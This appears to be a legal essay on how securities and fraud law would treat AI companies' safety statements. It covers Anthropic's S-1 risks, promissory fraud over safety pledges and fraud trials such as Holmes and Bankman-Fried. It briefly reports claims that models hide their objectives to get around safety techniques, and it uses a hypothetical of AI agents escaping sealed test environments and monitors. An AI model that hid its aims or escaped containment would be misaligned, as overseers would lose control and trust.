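Anthropic gave investors an unusually grim list of risks, which takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. It also said autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) could undermine that work.

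Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Under *Omnicare*, a court would read these warnings alongside any opinion in the filing that sounded more confident, which would make it harder for an investor to claim they were misled.

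Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and played down the danger "quite a lot". That may be a fair criticism of the filing's emphasis, but it isn't enough for a lawsuit under Section 11, which doesn't require a company to describe a risk as vividly as its critics would. A buyer would have to name a material fact that Anthropic left out.

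State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published on September 9, before the filing, argued that if Anthropic described the danger as its staff did, it would give useful material to plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators, but if it played the danger down, its staff would be on record contradicting it. The article predicted that Anthropic would translate catastrophic risk into business risks, such as regulation and damage to its reputation. This was only partly right, because Anthropic also mentioned existential risk directly.

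The staff statements behind this argument came from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Coxon, a researcher, resigned on September 8 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. State of AI quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that the risk from current models is low and that he was worried about future systems that can improve themselves.

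Hubinger's remarks don't show that the filing was misleading. To use them under *Omnicare*, a buyer would have to find an opinion in the filing that the remarks undercut, such as a stated belief that Anthropic already has an adequate plan for aligning superintelligence. If there were one, a court would probably give Hubinger's view a lot of weight because, unlike the junior attorney in *Omnicare*'s example, he is in charge of the relevant work. But the filing's warning that AI could be catastrophic and its admission that people inside the company worry about this are broadly consistent with what he wrote. His remarks had also been public for nearly seven weeks when Anthropic filed, so a buyer would find it hard to argue that the company had hidden them.

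## How far does the law protect predictions and promises about future safeguards?

Many safety claims concern safeguards that don't exist yet. A company may forecast that next year's monitoring system will catch escaping agents, or promise to hold back a model until the system is ready. Congress gave many such statements extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which also requires investors who sue to show a strong inference of scienter. Congress worried that fear of lawsuits kept managers from telling investors what they expected.

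### Two shields for a forecast

The U.S. Code defines "forward-looking statement" with a list that includes projections of revenue and other financial items, forecasts of economic performance, management's "plans and objectives" for its operations and products, and the assumptions behind any of these. "We plan to have a monitoring system by June that catches 99% of escape attempts" fits the definition because it is an objective for a product. A broader prediction, such as "No AI system will cause a catastrophe this decade", may not fit any category on the list.

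Investors can't recover damages over a material forward-looking statement if either of two shields applies:

1. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make things turn out differently.
2. The investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If a company made the statement, an executive officer who made or approved it must have had that knowledge.

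Under the second shield, even severe recklessness is not enough for liability. The law therefore gives the most protection where motivated optimism is most likely, since it is easier to believe what one wants about next year's safeguards than about last week's log. The shield protects Officer D, who sincerely explains away bad signs, even in courts that might otherwise call D reckless.

Officer B's position is less certain. Suppose B approved the 99% forecast after canceling a pilot test that might have shown 60%. *Global-Tech* treats willful blindness as knowledge, but Congress required "actual knowledge" here. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a pensions case, the Supreme Court held that the same words in another statute require real awareness. It left open whether evidence of willful blindness could help prove that awareness.

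Officer C could lose the second shield if C knew that almost no testing supported the 99%. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), both sides accepted the SEC's view that someone who makes a forecast implies that they believe it, have a reasonable basis for it, and know of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. A speaker who knows that any of these is untrue knows that the forecast is misleading.

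But *Slayton* shows how hard this is to prove. American Express had lost $182 million on risky debt in the first quarter of 2001. In early May its chief executive, Kenneth Chenault, asked how bad further losses might be, and a colleague answered, "We really don't know enough to even give you a range." On May 15 the company told investors that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower" than in the first quarter. In July it announced a loss of $826 million.

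The Second Circuit called the case close but upheld its dismissal. Chenault had ordered an investigation, its findings had "stunned" him, and the investors had suggested no reason why he would lie. The ruling seems generous to the company, which published a rough range days after its executives admitted they didn't have one.

The safe harbor covers only companies that already file public reports with the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings, so it did not protect Anthropic's S-1. A company also loses it for three years after certain convictions or government antifraud orders. The protection applies only to private suits under the federal securities laws, so it does not help a company against the SEC or against a hospital that sues for deceit. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* contains a parallel rule for claims under the Securities Act of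 1933, which matters when a company that is already public sells more shares.

### When a forecast rests on a false fact

A company can't protect a false statement about the present by attaching a prediction to it. Quality Systems sold record-keeping software to doctors. According to its investors, executives could see in real time that sales were dwindling, but the chief executive, Steven Plochocki, told analysts that the company's "pipeline" of expected sales "continues to build to record levels". The company predicted that earnings per share would grow by 20–25% in its 2013 fiscal year. They fell by 19% in the first quarter, by which time Plochocki had sold 87% of his shares.

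Fletcher (2017), in *In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, held for the Ninth Circuit that the safe harbor does not cover the part of a mixed statement that describes present or past facts. He added that if the company's claims about its sales pipeline were false, virtually no warning short of admitting it would have been "meaningful" for the forecasts that relied on them. The company said it had shown conference audiences a slide with 372 words of cautions. Assuming it had, Fletcher thought the slide was enough to protect two forecasts that executives made without mentioning the pipeline, but not the forecasts they tied to it.

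The hypothetical AI company would have the same problem if it wrote, "Because our test environments are sealed, we expect no escapes next year."

Courts sometimes disagree about what counts as a present fact. In 1996 the drug maker Ivax announced that "the challenges unique to this period in our history are now behind us." The Eleventh Circuit treated this as a forecast, because only later events could show whether it was true. By that reasoning, "Our containment problems are behind us" might also be a forecast, but "We have fixed all six faults" would not be. A California judge drew a similar line in the Tesla litigation. Jacobsen and Liu report that she treated projected launch dates for self-driving technology as protected, but the statement that its safety "bears out in the statistics" as actionable, although she dismissed the case.

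### Can a warning protect someone who knows better?

Because either shield is enough on its own, a speaker who gives adequate warnings can seemingly publish a forecast knowing it is false. The Eleventh Circuit accepted this in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (Cox, 1999). After its optimistic announcement, Ivax predicted a $43 million loss for the quarter, then reported a loss of $179 million. Most of the loss came from a $104 million write-down of goodwill, which is roughly the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought. Investors said that Ivax had planned the write-down and left it out of its warnings.

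In the Eleventh Circuit's *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999), Cox wrote that if the warnings are meaningful, "the defendants' state of mind is irrelevant". The warnings did not have to mention what eventually went wrong, as long as they covered risks of similar significance. The SEC then objected that this might protect a company that knowingly omitted a fact far more important than any risk it listed. In April 2000 the panel replied only that nobody had made this argument in time and that it had not considered it.

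In *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, the Seventh Circuit was less trusting. Baxter, a maker of medical products, kept repeating its growth forecasts for 2002 until disappointing results sent its shares from $43 to $32. Its warnings mentioned competition, manufacturing capacity, regulators and other risks. But Easterbrook (2004) noted that Baxter hadn't changed these warnings after it closed two low-cost plants or after a sterility failure destroyed more than $10 million of product. He thought that warnings must identify the principal risks a company faces at the time, and that the court couldn't tell whether Baxter's did until the investors had seen its documents.

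Critics complain that this makes the speaker's state of mind relevant again. Under the congressional report on the act, courts should not examine what the speaker knew or let plaintiffs use discovery to find out. In *Slayton*, the Second Circuit found these instructions hard to follow, because judges can't decide which risks were important without asking which ones the company knew about. The court asked Congress for guidance and avoided the question by holding that American Express's warning was too vague. The judges paraphrased the warning as "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio."

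The statute's wording supports Cox on the narrow point that knowledge doesn't matter once the warnings are good enough. Easterbrook better explains what counts as "good enough", since a list that omits the main danger does little to inform investors. His test is, at least formally, about the risks a company objectively faced, even if the best evidence of those risks is in its executives' emails.

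Suppose the AI company's executives predict that the new monitoring system will be ready by June, although their lead engineer has told them that the method doesn't work. They warn investors about competition, chip shortages and new regulation. If investors sue, a judge in Miami might dismiss the case because of those warnings, whereas one in Chicago would probably let the investors see the engineer's messages before deciding.

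Easterbrook didn't think companies had to explain everything that could go wrong, because Baxter's rivals could have used the details of its sterility failure. An AI company has an even better reason to hold back details of a weak safeguard, because attackers could use them. But the company could disclose that the safeguard has failed in tests without explaining how to defeat it.

### Warning of something that has already happened

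Warnings can themselves mislead. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business and reputation. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. In the Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), two of the three judges held that investors had adequately alleged that the warning was misleading, because it presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialized. The majority left the other elements of the claim for the trial judge to decide.

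The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that supported Facebook, argues that risk disclosures are inherently about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as history. That is right about some warnings, since an investor who reads that fire could damage a retailer's warehouses wouldn't conclude that the retailer has never had a fire. The argument is weaker for a rare and serious event, which investors would expect the company to mention if it had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

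It would therefore be risky for an executive to say "Our agents could escape their test environments" while knowing that one already had. The company could also lose the safe harbor's first protection, which requires meaningful warnings. Pillsbury's *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2015) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that warnings can't be meaningful if they don't account for historical facts.

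If the company knew only of six unexplained connections, the case would be harder. In *Slayton*, the Second Circuit distinguished a loss that had already occurred from one that executives merely had reason to expect. D might argue that the word "could" honestly described D's belief.

### Promises that nobody meant to keep

The hypothetical company also promised to release no model until outside testers cleared it. Breaking that promise later would not by itself be fraud. But a promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, so a promise made without that intention is a false statement about the present, which the law calls promissory fraud. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), English directors borrowed money from the public, saying it would expand their business, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that the state of a man's mind is as much a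 fact as the state of his digestion.

A promise is fraudulent only if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it when making it. The California Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that breaking the promise doesn't prove this alone. Better evidence includes quickly repudiating the promise, never trying to perform it, or continuing to reassure people after it was clear that the speaker wouldn't perform it.

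The timing of intent decided a mortgage case against Countrywide. The company had contracts to sell investment-quality loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. A jury found that it had knowingly sold them bad loans, and a judge imposed penalties of about $1.27 billion. In 2016 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the government had not shown that anyone meant to break the promises when Countrywide made the contracts.

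Motivated belief is especially easy to sustain when it concerns promises. D can sincerely intend to pause at a dangerous point in the future, because the intention doesn't require D to give up anything today. When that point arrives, D may just as sincerely decide that the danger has been exaggerated. Neither step is promissory fraud. C might be liable for announcing a pause as certain while believing there was only a 30% chance that the company would go through with it, though courts have set no threshold for how sure a person making a promise must be.

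### Two safety promises

In July 2023, OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It gave the effort four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

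If that report is accurate, OpenAI made little attempt to keep its promise, which is the kind of evidence described in *Tenzer*. But OpenAI could reply that it had four years to deliver, or that demand for its products left less computing power than it had expected. Internal budgets from July 2023 would help show which explanation is true. If nobody had planned how to supply the 20%, the promise would look much worse.

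Anthropic's change came later and more openly. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions, dated between September 2023 and May 2026, of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment.

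Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company defended the change by arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold. In giving the second reason, Anthropic was unusually frank about how a safety promise can encourage motivated belief.

There is decent evidence that Anthropic meant to follow the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late and that others had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that never intended to comply would have little reason to track such lapses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with putting one demanding set of safeguards in place but complains that it changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

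The policy had also always contained an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", but from version 2 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". Williams and Freund note that the exception was in a footnote, and fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

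That criticism supports a different legal claim from promissory fraud. A customer could argue that the prominent promise was a half-truth without the footnote, but Anthropic would answer that it published both in the same document.

The dates would matter most in a promissory fraud case. Anthropic published version 2.2 in May 2025, about nine months before it dropped the pause. If its leaders had already decided by then to abandon the commitment, repeating it would have been a new false statement, even if they had been sincere in 2023. Nothing in the published versions suggests that they had decided this, and only internal records could settle the question.

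The safe harbor would not protect Anthropic in a suit over the older versions of its policy, because it was not yet a reporting company. It could protect later forecasts and plans now that Anthropic's shares are public, but Anthropic also promises less in them. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "no hard commitments", and since April 2026 the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

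## Does honest belief protect an executive charged with fraud?

Criminal prosecutors don't have to overcome the safe harbor, and they can get a company's internal records before they file charges. The usual charge against an executive who misled investors or customers is wire fraud, a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to get money or property through material falsehoods, the use of electronic communications in that scheme, and an intent to defraud.

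An executive who honestly believed the statements had no intent to defraud. Prosecutors have to prove that intent, so the executive doesn't have to prove good faith. The Supreme Court took this view of good faith in *Durland v. United States* (1896), about a man who sold bonds by mail and, according to prosecutors, never meant to pay the promised returns. The justices upheld his conviction but said it could not have stood if he had believed his company could earn enough to pay, "no matter how visionary might seem the scheme".

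### The pilot who said wages weren't income

John Cheek, an American Airlines pilot, stopped filing tax returns after 1979 and claimed as many as 60 withholding allowances, which reduced the tax taken from his pay. He had attended seminars run by a group that thought the federal income tax was unconstitutional. He testified that he sincerely believed, among other things, that his wages were not income. By then, courts in four civil cases had told him that many of his arguments were frivolous or had failed repeatedly, and a lawyer had given him similar advice.

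The jurors at Cheek's criminal trial twice told the judge that they disagreed about whether he "honestly & reasonably" believed he owed nothing. The judge answered that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defense, and the jury convicted him about two hours later. At least two jurors wrote notes saying they thought he was sincere.

In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Cheek's conviction. The tax crimes applied only to people who acted "willfully", which means intentionally violating a legal duty they know about. A person who truly thinks he has no such duty doesn't know about it, however foolish his reasons. Still, the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more likely jurors are to decide that the defendant knew the law and merely disagreed with it. Jurors at a second trial rejected Cheek's claim of belief, and he received a sentence of a year and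 a day.

The majority did not extend this protection to Cheek's belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because someone who argues that a law is invalid has evidently understood what it requires. Justice Scalia thought the distinction made no sense, since a person who believes a law is void doesn't think it imposes a duty either. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, could not understand how a competent adult could claim not to know that wages are income. He feared that the decision would encourage taxpayers "to cling to frivolous views" in the hope of persuading a jury that they were sincere.

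The justices in *Cheek* made an exception to the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse because tax law is complex, so an executive can't use the case to argue that she didn't realize lying to investors was illegal. But its reasoning about belief also applies to facts, because nobody can know that a statement is false while believing that it is true. That reasoning helps Officer D even if D's explanation of the log was bad. The majority also didn't treat the large amount of money Cheek's belief saved him as relevant, so the law of willfulness seems to protect motivated beliefs as long as they are sincere.

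### Believing the claim and believing in the company

Founders charged with fraud often say that they believed in their companies. They may have, but the legal question is usually whether they believed their statements were true. In *United States v. Benny* (1986), the Ninth Circuit distinguished an honest belief that a statement is true, which can negate intent to defraud, from a belief that the victim will get the money back, which it called "no defense at all".

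Federal judges in New York often instruct jurors that believing nobody would lose money in the end is no defense if the defendant lied to get it. Lawyers call this a "no ultimate harm" instruction. The usual justification is that the lie took away the victims' chance to decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

The Supreme Court strengthened that position in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor won public work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, then argued that the state got the paint job it paid for. The justices held that using a material lie to get someone's money can be wire fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause them a financial loss.

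The instruction can mislead jurors. In *United States v. Rossomando* (1998), a retired New York firefighter had understated his earnings to his pension fund. He said he thought even his true earnings were too low to affect his pension, so he never expected the fund to lose anything, even briefly. The Second Circuit reversed his conviction because jurors might have thought the instruction ruled out that defense. Courts have since treated the case as unusual.

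Whether confidence in eventual success protects an officer depends on what the company's safety statement said. Suppose an officer knows that the test environments leak but is sure that engineers will fix them before anyone gets hurt. That confidence is no defense if the officer writes "our environments are sealed", because that statement describes the present. It would be a good defense if the officer had written "we expect to fix the leaks by June", because the officer would have believed that statement.

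### What Elizabeth Holmes believed

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a pricked finger. The company developed 300 such tests but ran only 12 of them on its own device, the Edison. It ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

At Elizabeth Holmes's trial in California, her lawyer, Kevin Downey, argued that she had sincerely believed in the technology. He stressed that she never sold a share, even as the company collapsed (Fortune, *Jury begins deliberations in fraud trial of Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes*, 2021), and that she agreed when a new laboratory director told her in 2016 to void thousands of tests (Courthouse News). The prosecutor, John Bostic, replied that Theranos had suffered from a lack of honesty rather than "a lack of effort" (The Almanac, 2021). He presented her devotion as a motive, telling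 jurors that she lied because she was "desperate for the company to succeed" (BuzzFeed News).

In January 2022, the jurors convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against people who invested in 2014. They could not agree on the counts involving three earlier investors, and they acquitted her of defrauding patients. A separate jury convicted Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, on every count, including those involving patients. He had overseen the patient-testing laboratory, which may partly explain the difference.

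Holmes sometimes behaved like Officer D. Employees warned her that the Edison kept failing quality checks, and she dismissed their concerns or offered other explanations. When the laboratory director said the devices had apparently never worked properly, she blamed poor controls in the laboratory. If prosecutors had charged her only with overstating the Edison's accuracy, jurors would have had to decide whether she believed those explanations.

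But prosecutors also had evidence about claims she could hardly have been mistaken about. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2025) describes much of it:

- Holmes admitted putting the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised the device. She described the reports to Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, as the companies' independent validation. Their representatives testified that they had neither validated the technology nor authorized the logos.
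- Theranos staged demonstrations for important visitors, who thought a device in the room was testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.
- An investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him Theranos had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. The company's controller testified that it had no revenue at all in 2012 or 2013.

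Holmes testified that she added the logos to show that Theranos had done the work in partnership with the drug companies, and that she wished she had done it differently. That explanation is possible, but an executive who thinks the real evidence is good enough has little reason to present it as someone else's.

One juror, Wayne Kaatz, later told ABC News that the jurors thought Holmes still believed in her technology. If he spoke for the others, they accepted much of Downey's argument and convicted her anyway. This was consistent, because Holmes could believe that the Edison would work one day and still know that Pfizer had not endorsed it.

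On appeal, Holmes objected to the use of a report by the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories. Its inspectors had found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy", but Theranos received the report in January 2016, after the statements to investors. The Ninth Circuit held that jurors could use the report as evidence of her state of mind, because what she knew about the laboratory in late 2015 and early 2016 made it more likely that she had known earlier. The trial judge had told jurors not to convict her just for breaking laboratory rules. Unlike Downey, the court also saw the voided tests as an admission that the results had always been unreliable.

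That reasoning would worry an honest executive. If an AI agent escaped and an official report then described the test environments as obviously defective, prosecutors might use the report to suggest that D knew about the defects all along. The inference is fair if everyone in the laboratory could see the problem at the time, but weaker if the problem looks obvious only after the escape.

The judges upheld both defendants' convictions in February 2025 and again in an amended opinion that December (*United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes*, 2025). Holmes asked the Trump administration to shorten her 135-month sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026), and officials have reportedly approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

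### Sam Bankman-Fried takes the stand

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm. Alameda spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them.

Bankman-Fried testified at his 2023 trial in New York. He admitted serious mistakes, such as having no proper risk management, but denied defrauding anyone. He said he had thought that FTX's rules allowed Alameda to borrow from the exchange and that Alameda could cover its debts. He testified that he learned only in the fall of 2022 that Alameda owed customers about $8 billion. On cross-examination, he repeatedly said he couldn't recall his earlier statements, and prosecutors then showed many of them to the jury.

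Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, said Bankman-Fried had told him to change the exchange's code so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero, a privilege other customers didn't have. Bankman-Fried had told the public that Alameda's account was like everyone else's. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, testified that she drew up seven versions of its balance sheet for a worried lender in June 2022, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX.

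Ellison's testimony was especially damaging. Someone who honestly thinks a debt is proper might not mention it, but has much less reason to choose the version of the accounts that hides it best. The defense could fairly point out that cooperating witnesses hope for shorter sentences, but jurors also had the code and the seven balance sheets, which didn't depend on the witnesses' honesty.

Judge Lewis Kaplan told jurors that they could not convict Bankman-Fried if he had acted in good faith, but that believing customers would eventually get their money back did not excuse lying to them. They convicted him on all seven counts after a few hours. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. He found that Bankman-Fried had lied on the stand about when he learned that Alameda had spent customers' money, and compared him to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter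 sentence for repaying his victims.

His appeal depends partly on whether believing that customers would eventually be repaid can be evidence of good faith. His lawyers say Kaplan let prosecutors tell jurors that customers had lost billions, but excluded evidence that FTX's investments, including a stake in Anthropic, might have been worth enough to repay them. They argue that this evidence would have made his claim of good faith more believable. The Second Circuit heard the appeal in November 2025.

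That argument has some merit, because a man who thinks his companies have plenty of money is more likely to believe that customers' deposits are safe. But solvency doesn't make a false statement true, and it is much harder to see how the investments could explain the hidden borrowing.

### The truck that rolled downhill

Trevor Milton founded Nikola, which planned to make electric and hydrogen trucks. At a 2016 event, he said its first truck was fully functional, although it was missing essential parts. Nikola later published a video of the truck "in motion". To film it, employees had towed the truck up a slope and let it roll down.

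Milton's lawyers argued that he was an enthusiastic founder describing his company's plans, and that colleagues had approved much of the same message. He did not testify. Prosecutors called Nikola executives who had warned him about exaggerating in interviews and on social media. In October 2022, a New York jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of a second securities count. He received a four-year sentence.

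Milton may well have believed that Nikola would build working trucks, but he described plans as things the company had already done. AI companies could easily do the same, for example by saying "our monitoring catches escaping agents" about a system that engineers are still designing.

President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025, while Milton was free pending appeal. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's campaign fund shortly before the 2024 election, and Trump said prosecutors had targeted Milton for supporting him. The pardon ended both the punishment and investors' chance of restitution through the criminal case. It involved no finding that Milton had believed his statements, so it is not evidence for or against the strength of his defense.

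### An AI founder's dashboard

Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases with one tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he told investors the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million. The indictment, announced in April 2025, alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

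Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so he could plausibly say that he expected the automation to work eventually. But prosecutors allege that he knew the app's actual automation rate. They say he restricted access to a dashboard that displayed it, told employees to keep it secret, and falsely called the data a "trade secret". If they can prove this, he will struggle to argue that he believed the app was already automated.

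Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has ruled on the allegations. In December 2025, a court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). He also faces a parallel civil complaint from the SEC (2025).

Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports a recent, somewhat similar case, in which a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of falsely telling investors that his company's automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement.

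### When executives say nobody told them

Some executives claim that they did not know the facts, rather than that they believed their statements. Prosecutors often respond by asking for the ostrich instruction, which lets jurors treat willful blindness as knowledge.

Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, testified in 2006 that he had believed the energy company was healthy and had not known about the frauds others committed there. Prosecutors argued mainly that he did know. The judge also told jurors that they could infer knowledge if Skilling had deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise have been obvious, but not if he had merely been careless or foolish. The jury convicted him on 19 of 28 counts.

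On appeal, Skilling argued that the evidence didn't justify the instruction. In 2009 the Fifth Circuit held that any error in giving it was harmless because prosecutors had presented substantial evidence that he actually knew of the fraud. The Second Circuit had earlier upheld a similar instruction in the case of Bernard Ebbers, the head of the telephone company WorldCom, who said his finance chief had hidden an accounting fraud from him.

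The instruction is useful to prosecutors because a chief executive can arrange for subordinates to handle bad news. Without the instruction, a jury that found such an arrangement might feel obliged to acquit. But jurors also expect someone paid millions of dollars to know what the company is doing. They can easily go from thinking "he should have known" to thinking "he must have closed his eyes", though only the second is a crime. In the case of the bookmaker's landlord, Judge Posner wrote that the most powerful criticism of the instruction is that it tends to let juries convict people for negligence.

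Judges try to prevent this by warning jurors that carelessness isn't enough to convict, and many also explain good faith. In one wire-fraud trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota, the *Final Instructions to the Jury* covered good faith in instruction 4 and willful blindness in instruction 6. The two are consistent in theory, since an honest belief usually rules out willful blindness.

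The harmless-error rule makes the objection to willful-blindness instructions hard to answer. Jurors don't say whether they convicted because the executive knew about the fraud or avoided learning about it. If the evidence of knowledge was strong, an appeals court will usually assume that the instruction didn't affect the verdict. That is a reasonable guess about Skilling's trial, but the rule means prosecutors risk little by asking for the instruction when they don't need it.

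Officer D read the log, so a prosecutor who wanted the instruction would have to argue that D settled on a comforting explanation in order to avoid asking an engineer. The prosecutor would also need evidence that D suspected the truth.

### The evidence Officer D doesn't leave

Prosecutors won these cases by showing that the executives' public statements didn't match what they did or said in private. Holmes put other companies' names on her reports, and Bankman-Fried chose a balance sheet that hid a debt. Jurors can't observe disbelief directly, but they can infer it from efforts to hide the facts.

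Officer D does none of this. D leaves the log where colleagues can read it, tells them the six connections are logging faults, and says the same thing to friends and to the public. Prosecutors could show that D had a warning and a reason to want an innocent explanation. This evidence might persuade some jurors, but it fits a sincere belief about as well as a lie, and prosecutors would have to prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt.

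These trials don't show how often jurors would acquit someone like D, because prosecutors tend to choose cases with better evidence. An honest AI executive might also appear to be concealing something. A company has good reason to restrict access to reports of how agents escape, and a jury might mistake that for what Saniger allegedly did with his dashboard. It would help D if the company had restricted all such reports, including the reassuring ones, under a written policy.

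The same lack of evidence can protect a careful liar. If Officer A knew that the environments leaked, told nobody and forged nothing, A's emails and files might look exactly like D's.

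## How well can courts and jurors tell honest belief from guilty knowledge?

If the files can't separate Officer A from Officer D, jurors have to judge the two by their testimony, and people are bad at that. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They caught 47% of the lies and disbelieved 39% of the true statements. Most had no documents to check the story against, so a jury with emails and logs should do better.

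Jurors also have to fit what they find into the law's categories, and researchers have tested that more directly.

### Do people separate knowing from reckless conduct?

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reports online experiments with 1,326 American adults. The researchers wrote 150 three-sentence stories in which a man named John causes some harm. In one set, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Only the middle sentence changed, to show whether John wanted the harm, was practically certain of it, knew of a substantial risk, carelessly missed the risk, or was blameless.

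In one experiment, 201 participants sorted these stories with the legal definitions in front of them. They labeled 40% of the reckless stories "reckless" and 42% "knowing". Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. Without definitions, their ratings for knowing and reckless conduct differed reliably in only 6 of the 30 sets of stories, and in one of those they gave the reckless John the higher rating. Giving participants the definitions didn't help.

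The stories' wording may have been partly to blame. Some of the reckless stories said that John realized harm was "very likely", which is close to knowledge, although nine criminal law professors had sorted 84% of the stories as intended. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) therefore tried clearer definitions on some of the 1,613 new participants in *The Language of Mens Rea*.

| John's mental state | Sorted correctly, 2011 | Sorted correctly, clearer definitions | Average punishment, clearer definitions |
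|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

Changing "realizes it is very likely" to "realizes there is some risk" in the reckless stories made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 42% to 70%. Some of that gain presumably came from making John's risk smaller, which moved the reckless cases further from the knowing ones. But participants still didn't widen the gap between the punishments they gave for knowing and reckless conduct. Many people apparently can see the difference but don't think it matters much.

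Paul Robinson and John Darley had found the opposite in the early 1990s, when their participants punished knowing conduct more than reckless conduct. But those participants could easily see the differences because they read every version of each story together, whereas a jury hears about only one defendant.

### Convicting people for suspecting

These stories concerned harm that John might cause in the future. A claim that test environments are sealed concerns an existing fact, which makes a later set of experiments more relevant. In *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), Ginther, Shen and colleagues gave 628 participants stories about nine crimes that depend on such a fact, such as whether a bag contains drugs. In the first experiment, participants had to infer John's mental state from the evidence, as jurors do.

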